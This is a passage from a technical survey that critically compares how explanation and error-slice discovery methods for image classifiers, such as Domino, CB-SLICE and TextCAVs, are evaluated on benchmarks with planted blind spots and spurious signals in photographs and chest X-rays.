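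Neither score drops when a method leaves out most of a group. For example, slice A would miss 131 of the 155 land birds on water in the validation set that Konforti and colleagues use. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why papers rarely report recall, the share of the true group that a method finds. A method may split one true group into several slices or merge two groups into one, and recall then depends heavily on how the scorer matches slices to groups. Konforti and colleagues also defend purity, arguing that small, uniform slices can separate different failures within a broad group.

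Precision@10 favors methods that return more slices, because it scores each true group by its best-matching slice. It also scores each run of a method on few images, only twenty for a dataset with two true groups.

### Domino and its 1,235 settings

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, needs a classifier's predictions but no access to its internals. It first embeds each picture with a separate image-text model, which for photographs is CLIP. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the pictures as coming from a number of overlapping clusters. Each cluster $S_j$ has its own typical embeddings, true labels and predictions, and the fit maximises

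$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction. The exponent $\gamma$, which they set to 10, makes shared errors count for more relative to shared appearance. Pictures of birds indoors in which the classifier saw no bird would form a good cluster, because they look alike and the classifier got them wrong in the same way. Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which the labels and predictions differ most.

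To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average for its most common class. Without the subtraction, the best description of almost any group of birds would be "bird". Domino then picks the phrase whose text embedding lies furthest in the remaining direction. For one set of photographs, the candidates were the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. This step doesn't use the classifier, so the phrase describes what the pictures' CLIP embeddings have in common.

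Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one known slice. Of these, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity over time. They created the slices in three ways:

| Slice type | How they created it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare group | A subclass makes up only 1–10% of its class | 202 |
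| Spurious correlation | The class has a correlation of 0.2–0.8 with another label | 706 |
| Noisy labels | Up to 30% of a subclass has wrong labels | 327 |

Domino recovered the known slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, its clustering step reached a mean Precision@10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. But on correlation slices, which make up more than half of the settings and matter most for concept-based explanations, a simple baseline that uses no concepts did better. It groups pictures only by true label and prediction, so one group might be "birds that the classifier missed".

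When describing slices, Domino ranks the exact name first in 35% of settings, according to the paper's headline figure. The detailed results, which cover only photographs and also count synonyms, are 34.7% for rare slices, 41.0% for correlation slices and 39.0% for noisy-label slices. These are good results given that there are thousands of candidate phrases.

A correct name for a group of errors may not identify their cause, as one of the paper's examples shows. In three EEG settings, a seizure classifier did badly on young patients, once because they were rare in the training data, once because of a correlation and once because of wrong labels. Domino described all three slices with phrases about young age. Each description was correct, but a developer would need to collect more recordings in the first case, break the correlation in the second and fix the labels in the third.

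Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran tests on simulated predictions, generated at random with a higher error rate inside the chosen slice than outside it. A trained classifier may have weaknesses that nobody has labelled, and a method that finds one of them is marked wrong. Simulating the predictions reduces this problem, but it also means that a method can get a perfect score when the errors don't come from anything a network has learned.

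### Knowing every blind spot

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, dealt with unlabelled weaknesses by generating the pictures themselves. Their framework, SpotCheck, draws simple scenes with squares, circles, rectangles and text, which vary in size, colour, texture and position. The classifier has to detect whether a scene contains a square. To create a blind spot, the researchers choose a combination of features, such as a square together with a blue circle, and mislabel every training picture that has it.

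They trained 100 classifiers with one to three blind spots each. Accuracy was about 99% outside the blind spots and near zero inside them, which rules out other large weaknesses. Knowing all the blind spots let them measure a discovery rate and a false discovery rate, which Precision@10 leaves out. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found. They count a blind spot as found if the method's slices that each lie at least 80% within it together cover at least 80% of it. The false discovery rate is the share of proposed slices that match no blind spot.

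| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate | Discovery rate on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

PlaneSpot, their own method, compresses the classifier's embedding to two dimensions before clustering. Every method found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them, often because it merged several into one slice. All methods but Spotlight did worse on narrowly defined blind spots, such as those requiring seven features rather than five. Blind spots that depended on the square's position were harder for every method to find. Results also depended heavily on each method's settings, which a developer who doesn't know the blind spots has no obvious way to tune.

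The last column of the table comes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Plumb and colleagues tried to create blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in animal detectors, again by mislabelling training pictures. Discovery rates fell sharply even though they relaxed both thresholds from 80% to 50%. The effects of the blind spots' number and narrowness also appeared in the photographs. Only 65 of the 90 classifiers in the main pool learned all their intended blind spots, so mislabelling training pictures doesn't guarantee that a classifier will learn them.

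For ordinary photographs, researchers can't list every possible weakness in advance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of coherence that needs no slice labels. It links each picture to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, then divides the number of links that stay inside a slice by the number of pictures in that slice. A slice of 20 pictures with 100 such links has a compactness of 5. The paper's search method, MCSD, looks for slices with both high error and many internal links.

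MCSD's slices are compact because the method maximises compactness. Better evidence for the method comes from the published version of Domino's own benchmark, where MCSD has a Precision@10 of 0.47 against Domino's 0.36 on correlation slices and 0.61 against 0.53 on rare ones. PlaneSpot, the best method on SpotCheck, ranks last of the four methods on every slice type in this benchmark. A high rank on one benchmark seems to be a poor predictor of rank on another, and in each of these papers the proposed method performs best. People may also be unable to name a compact slice, because images can be close together in an embedding for reasons nobody can put into words.

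### Slices inside a concept bottleneck

Konforti and colleagues object that Domino gets its descriptions from a model unconnected to the classifier. Their method, CB-SLICE, works on a concept bottleneck model, so its descriptions come from concepts that the classifier itself uses.

It starts with the validation pictures that the CBM got wrong and looks for the concepts that most affect the predictions. For each concept $i$ it calculates

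$$T_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\,D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat{y}),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the CBM's probability that the concept is present, $\hat{y}$ is its original class prediction, and the subscripts mark the predictions after setting the concept to absent or present. $D$ measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. CB-SLICE keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters the misclassified pictures by their predicted values. The fit favours clusters whose pictures share both their true concept labels and the CBM's predictions of them, so one cluster might hold birds that the CBM wrongly takes to be medium-sized.

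For the description, CB-SLICE again switches concepts on and off, this time measuring how much each one changes a picture's *cluster*. The five concepts with the largest effect become keywords, each marked as present or absent and as right or wrong. The keywords therefore identify what holds the group together, which may differ from what would correct the prediction. The formula also gives little weight to correcting concepts that the CBM gets wrong with confidence. If the CBM is 99% sure that an absent concept is present, the effect of setting it to absent has a weight of only 1%.

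The next table gives the results on jointly trained CBMs, averaged over five runs. The last column is a rough baseline, the expected score for taking all the misclassified pictures of each class, calculated from the accuracies and group sizes in the paper. It is much like the baseline that beat Domino on correlation slices.

| Dataset | Domino: Precision@10 | CB-SLICE: Precision@10 | Domino: purity | CB-SLICE: purity | All mistakes in the class |
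|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 | not available |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

On Waterbirds, for example, the CBM misclassifies 38 land birds, 30 of which are on water. Selecting all misclassified land birds therefore identifies the group of land birds on water with a precision of 0.79, without using any method. Selecting all misclassified water birds identifies water birds on land with a precision of only 0.28, because most of the misclassified water birds are on water.

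CB-SLICE beats this baseline on all three datasets where the baseline can be calculated, so it does more than collect mistakes. Domino has lower purity than the baseline on all three. Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE's advantage comes from using only misclassified images, and the baseline results partly support this explanation.

CB-SLICE also returned ten slices on Waterbirds to Domino's four, which gave it more chances of a good match. It uses the true concept labels of the validation pictures, and on Waterbirds these include the backgrounds that define the correct answer. Domino has to infer the background from the pictures. The labels can't fully explain CB-SLICE's lead, because HiBug2, a method that searches combinations of up to three concepts, also had them and scored 0.25 on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, CB-SLICE's lead over Domino in Precision@10 is small compared with the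 variation between runs (standard deviation 0.04 for CB-SLICE and 0.06 for Domino).

Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the classifier. Konforti and colleagues resampled the validation pictures so that mismatched birds were as rare as in training, which makes those groups harder to find and may account for some of the difference. Four of the eight methods that Zhang and colleagues compared reach 1.00 on Waterbirds, so their version of the test can no longer rank the best methods.

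CB-SLICE can show whether an error began in the concepts or in the step from concepts to class, which membership scores miss. For the (1,1) pairs without red, the CBM recognises both ones but still gives the wrong sum, because that combination of concepts was rare in training. In another slice, it misclassifies the right-hand 3 as a 2, then gives the correct sum for the digits it predicted. The (1,1) errors also qualify the paper's statement that in a CBM "systematic errors must originate from these concept predictions".

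However, these errors come from the CBM, and an ordinary network may make different ones. On outdoor cats, the ordinary network in the paper was 68% accurate, compared with 38% for the jointly trained CBM. A correct explanation of the CBM's mistakes may therefore not apply to the network a developer wants to debug.

### From a group to a cause

Precision@10 and purity measure only which images are in a group, so a method could attach any words to a perfect slice without changing either score. Konforti and colleagues judge their keywords only through examples. For one slice of women whom the CBM misclassified as men, Domino gave the description "man" and another method, Bias-to-Text, gave "native". CB-SLICE's keywords look much better, but chosen examples don't show how often the keywords are wrong. With a CBM, a stronger test would be to correct the keyword concepts and see whether this fixes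 more predictions than correcting the same number of other concepts.

Zhang and colleagues score the descriptions separately. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several object detectors and defined 21 failure patterns, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", with another 21 for a system that outlines objects. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the patterns. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each description a method produced was related to one of the patterns. For the detectors, 74% of the descriptions from GH-ESD were related to a pattern, and together they covered 90% of the patterns. The figures for HiBug2 were 36% and 71%. GH-ESD also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate its descriptions, so the judge may favour familiar wording. The patterns reflect what experts believed the errors had in common, so the scores again depend partly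 on plausibility.

Even a description that fits every picture in a slice can mislead. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would suggest that the classifier always fails on such pictures. CB-SLICE builds its slices entirely from mistakes, so the 100% error rate within a slice does not show how often the classifier fails on other pictures that fit the keywords. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study with human users, found that a description could match most of the images in a slice even though the model did not underperform on the full set of images that fit it. Different users also formed different hypotheses from the same slice. The study warns against measuring a method's usefulness by the number of images that match a description.

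The jointly trained CBM classifies about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so water alone isn't enough to cause its mistakes. Konforti and colleagues point to a more specific cause in one slice, where the CBM wrongly predicts "medium size" for land birds over a lake. About 94% of the birds with that label are water birds, as are practically all of those that appear with a lake. The wrong size and the lake together make the CBM more likely to predict "water bird".

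This doesn't rule out the background as a cause, though. The same CBM misclassifies 30 of the 155 land birds on water but only 8 of the 2,722 on land. If the birds pasted onto water are otherwise like those pasted onto land, fewer than one of the 155 would have been misclassified on a land background. Water would then be necessary for nearly all of these mistakes, though it would seldom be enough to cause one by itself. The water may even make the CBM misjudge the bird's size, in which case "water" and "medium size" describe two steps of the same error. Since the pictures are collages, experimenters could check this by pasting each misclassified bird onto a forest and seeing whether the predicted size and class both change.

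## Clinical images with a planted cause

Experimenters can stamp a mark on an X-ray without changing the anatomy, much as they can swap the background behind a bird. This is useful because test images usually come from the same hospitals as the training images and contain the same accidental clues, so a classifier that relies on those clues can score well without recognising the disease. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a pneumonia-detection network that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. The markers helped predict pneumonia because both the markers and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals.

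### A signal on one class

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations would alert someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

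The experiments use two medical tasks and one everyday task. The first network assigns a child's hand X-ray to one of five stages of development (12,282 training images). The second grades arthritis from 0 to 4 on a knee X-ray (5,778 training images), and the third recognises ten breeds of dog. In each task, only one class of training images, such as the pre-puberty hands or the grade 2 knees, contains an added signal. The signal is a small text tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

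A planted signal is useful only if the network learns to rely on it. To check this, Adebayo and colleagues take images without the signal that the network does *not* assign to the signal's class. They add the signal and count how many predictions switch to that class. If $f$ is the network, $x$ an image, $x_s$ the same image with the signal and $j$ the signal's class, the spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x_s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

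If a network places 150 untagged hands outside the pre-puberty class, and 135 of them switch to pre-puberty once they have a tag, its spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a network "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals. They call it "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals and every class, and they use normal networks as controls. They trained five networks of each kind and averaged the results.

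This gives stronger evidence than the dog(snow) training set, which only made it likely that the classifier would rely on snow. If a network correctly classifies an untagged hand as late puberty but classifies the tagged copy as pre-puberty, the tag caused the mistake, just as fading the green caused the mistakes about apples.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't use these switched images to score explanations of single mistakes. The concept method they tested is TCAV, Kim and colleagues' method for measuring how sensitive a whole class is to a concept. It would be easy to run CCE on the 135 switched hands in the example, where the right answer is to remove the tag. The 20 animal scenarios don't test whether a method can identify a concept to remove, because their mistakes come from a missing concept.

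### Known and unknown signals

The paper compares the explanations in three ways:

| Measure | What it compares | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection (K-SSD) | The spurious model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal explanation that points only to the signal | The method finds a signal that the user already suspects |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | The two models' explanations of images without the signal | The user would notice nothing wrong |
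| False alarm (FAM) | The two models' explanations of images with the signal | The method may blame the signal even when the network ignores it |

The second measure covers the engineer's situation, since she has only ordinary images and doesn't know what to look for.

The paper also tests four methods that produce heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the model. It scores how similar the heatmaps are to the ideal explanation, where 1 means identical. On tagged hands, the spurious model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81. With the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The normal model doesn't use the tag, but its heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal explanation for the tag. A user who saw only those heatmaps could easily conclude that the model relies on the tag.

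For the concept test on hands, a radiologist annotated six regions that matter for judging bone age, including the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues fitted CAVs for these regions and for the planted signals, using 325 images per concept and repeating each fit 100 times. They then compared the concept scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

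When the experimenters tested the planted signal as a concept, the scores revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they compared only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models for any of the three signals.

The second result is almost inevitable. A method that can choose only among parts of the hand cannot name a tag. At most, it could show suspicious shifts in the scores for those parts. Removing "bed" from CCE's concept bank was less severe because "sofa" and "bedclothes" remained and could indicate a bed, whereas no bone resembles a hospital tag. I read the result mainly as a warning about the concept list. If nobody thinks to include writing or hospital markings, the explanation will miss them, however good the CAVs are.

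The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the two models' scores are alike. The paper's results table gives only the outcome of each test, and with six anatomical concepts the tests could miss a small shift.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps are. But their table shows no significant difference on the false-alarm measure either, which by their own definition would indicate *more* false alarms. They presumably based their conclusion on the normal model's scores for the planted signals. Those scores are reasonable to consider, but they aren't what the measure describes.

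ACE finds concepts automatically, so it doesn't need the list. It cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts, which means it misses any signal that never becomes a segment of its own. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred users

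Similarity scores don't show what people would do with an explanation, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw a dog breed classifier, not one of the medical networks, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

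| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: spurious model | Warning: normal model | Warning: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concept activation helped people reject a defective model only if the signal was visible and they already knew about it.

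The ratings without a warning are less bleak than that conclusion suggests. All three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks each result as statistically significant. With concept scores, participants also rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, with or without a warning. The warning seems to have lowered both ratings by a point, which put the spurious model below the middle of the scale.

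I wouldn't put much weight on one-point differences, however. Participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain unless medians on a five-point scale are too coarse. The influential training images lowered ratings of the normal model too, so they may just have made people more cautious.

The concept labels for the dogs were also rough. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at one picture of each breed and noted, for instance, whether it had floppy ears. Each answer then applied to the whole breed. A CAV for "floppy ears" therefore separates some breeds from others and may reflect anything else those breeds have in common.

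### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain more information about unknown signals than these results suggest. They first criticised the measures by testing them on ideal heatmaps, which always pointed to the right place, and random ones, which contained only noise. The known-signal measure gave the ideal heatmaps 1.000 and the random ones 0.965. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between heatmap scores, but it matters less for the concept results, because Adebayo and colleagues judged those with a significance test.

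Cardozo and colleagues' Explainer Divergence Score uses a second classifier in place of a human user. For each planted signal, they train 100 networks with the signal and 100 without it, then generate explanations from all of them. They train the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell whether a network relies on the signal. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would achieve 0.5.

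They tested the score on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the signal. The ranges below cover the three signals.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The concept method, which uses a network's inner layers to estimate which concepts an image shows, did worst in five of the six comparisons. The exception was noise in dSprites, where it scored slightly higher than heatmaps, though within the margin of error. More surprisingly, concept explanations still scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on images that had no signal and belonged to another class. Cardozo and colleagues have no clear hypothesis for this. Learning the signal may change how a network represents unrelated images.

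The experiment shows that explanations can contain traces of a signal that people would overlook. But the signal was only loosely "unknown", because the second classifier learned from 140 networks whose status the experimenters knew, and it learned each signal separately. A hospital checking one network for a defect nobody has identified doesn't have 70 examples of that defect. Even a perfect score would mean only that the classifier can recognise a defective network, and the user would still not know whether to look for a tag or a stripe. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that the information is often imperceptible to people. Their reply leaves most of the earlier finding intact for concept-based explanations, which are supposed to give the reason in words, and it includes no clinical images.

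One detail of their analysis does suggest an advantage for CCE. They found that even an ideal concept explanation, which correctly lists the concepts in an image, reveals nothing when the signal is absent. For an untagged image, the explanation would correctly show no tag whether or not the network relies on tags. CCE identifies concepts that would *change* the prediction, so it can identify snow even when a dog image has none. For an untagged pre-puberty hand that the network misclassifies, CCE could similarly identify the missing tag, if "tag" is in its concept bank. Neither paper tests this kind of explanation.

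### A tag that reached a second disease

Other experimenters have planted marks in CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, according to *Beyond Invariance* (2022). In *Attri-Net* (2024), Sun, Woerner and colleagues added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training images showing an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

The classifier Attri-Net doesn't use named concepts. For each disease, it first generates a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of that disease, then predicts the disease from the map alone. The network also learns an average map for each disease, which shows the features it generally relies on. After the network was trained on the tagged images, its average map for cardiomegaly contained the legible text "CXR-ROOM1". A reader can identify the cause from the map, although the method doesn't name it.

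Sun and colleagues report that the top 10% of pixels in this map cover 74.7% of the tag, but elsewhere they define the score as the share of those pixels that fall on the tag. Under the second definition, the tag would have to cover at least 7.5% of the 320 by 320 pixel image, so the first seems more likely.

The tag also appeared faintly in the average map for edema, or fluid in the lungs, though nobody had planted it there. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a link between edema and an enlarged heart. Suppose, for example, that 40% of patients with edema have an enlarged heart, compared with 10% of other patients. If half of the images with an enlarged heart have the tag, it appears on 20% of the edema images but only 5% of the rest. A classifier can then learn to use the tag as evidence for edema.

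If scoring is based on the assumption that the planted tag affected only cardiomegaly, an explanation that names the tag for edema would count as a false alarm, even if the tag also affected edema predictions. It would be safer to measure the spurious score for every disease before deciding which answers are correct. The hand and knee tasks largely avoid this problem because each image belongs to exactly one class.

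Sun and colleagues also retrained the network with a penalty for map values in the outer part of the image, where the tag was. The overlap score fell from 0.747 to 0.002. The penalty acts directly on the map from which the score is calculated, so a large fall was to be expected. The penalty probably also made the classifier rely less on the tag, since the classifier uses only the map. But the part of the network that produces the map still receives the whole image and could, in principle, carry information about the tag into the centre. Adding the tag to untagged X-rays and counting how many predictions changed would show whether the classifier still relied on it.

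*DeCoDEx* (2024) uses a simpler mark, a black dot with a radius of nine pixels in the middle of CheXpert images. Most of the images with fluid around the lungs have the dot, and most of the healthy ones don't. The method generates a picture of how an X-ray would have to change for the prediction to change. Without DeCoDEx's correction, most of the changes affected the dot. With the correction, the dot stayed the same and the signs of disease changed. If the classifier relies on the dot, the first set of pictures explains its predictions more faithfully, but a scorer who rewards medically sensible changes could prefer the second.

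### Devices in place of tags

Experimenters can paste a mark onto an image and leave everything else unchanged. But in practice, the accidental clues are often tubes and wires inside or attached to the patient. Experimenters can't easily add these to an X-ray, so they plant the association by choosing which patients to include.

The same approach works for clues that nobody can point to in an image. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) linked fluid around the lungs to the patient's sex in about 100,000 CheXpert images. They compared ways to reduce reliance on the shortcut rather than ways to explain it, and found that a network's reliance on such clues depended on how strong the link was in training. A patient's sex would be a hard test for concept-based explanations because networks can readily predict it from chest X-rays,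 as *Beyond Invariance* notes, but a reader has no single mark to check.

For devices, a common source is MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and technical records of how the images were taken. It has labels for 14 categories, and software extracted most of these labels from the reports. They therefore depend on what a radiologist chose to mention, much as a snow label in MetaShift depends on what a worker wrote down.

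Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, used the reports to avoid collecting example images for every concept. They start with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, and fit a linear conversion from its embeddings to those of the classifier under study. Any sentence can then become a CAV. If $z_c$ is BiomedCLIP's embedding of the sentence, $M$ the conversion and $v_k$ the classifier's last-layer weights for disease $k$, the sensitivity to the sentence is

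$$S_{c,k} = v_k \cdot (M z_c).$$

The formula contains no patient's image, so each sentence gets one score per disease and the scores describe the classifier as a whole.

Nicolson and colleagues trained two classifiers for five labels, including atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They trained the standard one on the usual set of about 369,000 images. For the biased one, they removed all patients who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device. They then ranked 5,000 randomly chosen report sentences by sensitivity and examined the top 50 for each label.

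| | Standard classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences about atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| Top 50 sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| AUC for atelectasis, ordinary test images | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUC for atelectasis, test images with the same bias | not given | 0.81 |

The figures 13 and 44 are counts of sentences, not patients or mistakes. Nicolson and colleagues confirm this in their slides, where they also give the counts as 26% and 88%. They labelled the sentences themselves. The five highest-ranked sentences for the biased classifier all mentioned devices. One was "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately", which refers to a breathing tube and a feeding tube.

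AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random one without it. The biased classifier did much better on test images that shared its bias, which supports the claim that it had learned to use devices. The change in the sentences was also specific to atelectasis. For cardiomegaly, the share of relevant sentences fell only from 94% to 90%, and for fluid around the lungs it stayed at 100%.

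Choosing patients by their devices also changes other things. People with breathing tubes tend to be very ill, and bedside X-rays look different from those taken in a radiology department. As with the dogs in snow, the classifier may use some of these differences too. Removing patients also left fewer examples of atelectasis, which could account for part of the drop in AUC on ordinary images.

The standard classifier's 13 sentences show why the control is necessary. Its top five for atelectasis already included one about a feeding tube. Without a second classifier for comparison, a user couldn't tell whether this reflected a real association or an error in the conversion between the two models. Nicolson and colleagues name both as possible sources of the noise, along with the instability of gradients. A hospital that buys a classifier usually has no clean copy to compare it with, but TextCAVs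 had one in an earlier competition to find defects planted in ImageNet classifiers. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the method ranked concepts by how much the class's sensitivity differed between the altered network and the original. It identified all four secret defects and came third.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found "wiring" among the top concepts when a model classified CheXpert images as normal or abnormal. The images that most strongly activated the concept showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The finding is believable, but because nobody had planted the association, there is no known answer to confirm it.

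*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) plants a cause of classifier mistakes by using training data in which every patient with a collapsed lung has a chest drain. It extracts a large set of visual features from the images with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding into parts, only a few of which are active at once. An AI model then rates each feature from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious). A high rating means that the feature could mislead a classifier, but showing that it does requires testing the classifier itself.

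### Three defects in MIMIC-CXR

None of the TextCAVs results concern particular mistakes. Liu and colleagues come closer with their slice discovery method, which they tested on three defects planted in MIMIC-CXR classifiers.

The first classifier detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In its training images, support devices have a correlation of 0.7 with the *absence* of the disease, so it should tend to miss collapsed lungs in patients with devices. This reverses the usual link between drains and collapsed lungs. The second classifier detects an enlarged heart, and only 2% of its positive training images are side views. The third detects whether an X-ray shows any abnormal finding, and Liu and colleagues gave the wrong label to 30% of the frontal images that did show one.

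Each test had 100 runs. Every run drew 1,000 training images and 300 test images and trained a ResNet18 from scratch. The affected group always made up 60 of the 300 test images (20%). A run counted only if accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the affected group, which guards against including runs where the classifier never learned the defect.

Even with that requirement, many mistakes remain unexplained. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of the ordinary images and 60% of the affected ones. If the two groups are otherwise equally difficult, 30 of every 40 mistakes in the affected group would have happened anyway. A network trained from scratch on 1,000 X-rays probably makes many mistakes unrelated to the planted defect. The defect therefore explains why the group's accuracy is lower, but it may not explain most of the individual errors in the group.

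The method groups images with Domino's clustering step and returns up to five slices. It can use the images, the reports, the technical metadata or a combination. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that belong to the affected group. The other figures are average Precision@10.

| Planted defect | Baseline | Images only | Best result | Input for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
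| Devices linked to no pneumothorax | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 | Images and metadata |
| Few side views of an enlarged heart | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 | Metadata only |
| Wrong labels on frontal images | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 | Reports and metadata |

The comparison with the baseline favours the method, because Liu and colleagues report only the slice with the highest Precision@10 in each run. Picking that slice requires knowing which images belong to the affected group. A user who doesn't know the defect would have to look at all the slices and guess which one matters.

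Picking the best slice can raise the score considerably even if the slices are meaningless. Suppose a method drew groups of ten at random from the misclassified images in the device test, where the baseline is 0.47. The better of two groups would score 0.56 on average, and the best of five would score 0.65. The image-only score of 0.57 and the best result, 0.64, both fall within that range. The comparison is rough because the method clusters all the test images, so its slices can include correctly classified ones. Still, the device result is weak evidence that the method found the planted group.

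The side-view result holds up much better. The best of five random groups would score about 0.47, well below the image-only score of 0.62. For the wrong labels, the image-only method doesn't beat the baseline even with this best-of-five selection, and only three of the seven input combinations do.

The metadata score of 0.91 for side views comes from records that state whether an X-ray is a side view, so the input already contains the answer. Such a method could be very useful to a hospital with good records, but the score is little evidence that a method can discover an unknown cause from images. The records also identify the frontal images, yet metadata alone scored only 0.364 on the wrong-label test, and more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of affected images, and all the scores improved when they raised the affected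 group's share of the test set from 20% to 30%. In a single preliminary run, clustering only the misclassified images of each class more than doubled precision for every input except metadata alone.

The method's distinctive words, such as "tube" and "lateral", consistently identify the planted attributes, even in the device test, where the slices were barely better than chance. For the wrong labels, the most distinctive word was "portable". Liu and colleagues count this as a success because portable machines take frontal images. But a hospital that read "portable" as the cause might check its bedside machines when the actual fault was incorrect labels.

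## Clinical images whose error cause is read from the data records

Tags and stripes are artificial, and a classifier misled by one may respond differently to gaps in real hospital data. An alternative is to leave the images unaltered, look up what the training set lacked, and treat that gap as the likely cause of the mistakes. Such mistakes could occur in a hospital, but their cause is only inferred. X-rays taken from the side, for instance, may be hard for any classifier to read even when the training set includes them, and a training set that lacks one thing usually lacks others too.

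Abid and colleagues tested CCE on two such gaps, a shortage of dark skin in a set of photographs and the absence of side views in a set of X-rays.

### Too few photographs of dark skin

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh et al., 2021) introduced Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, with between 53 and 653 photographs per condition. Most photographs are labeled with a Fitzpatrick skin type, from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). According to *CIRCLe* (2022), the scale originally described how skin reacts to the sun. Abid and colleagues count 7,755 photographs of types 1 and 2, 6,089 of types 3 and 4, and 2,168 of types 5 and 6.

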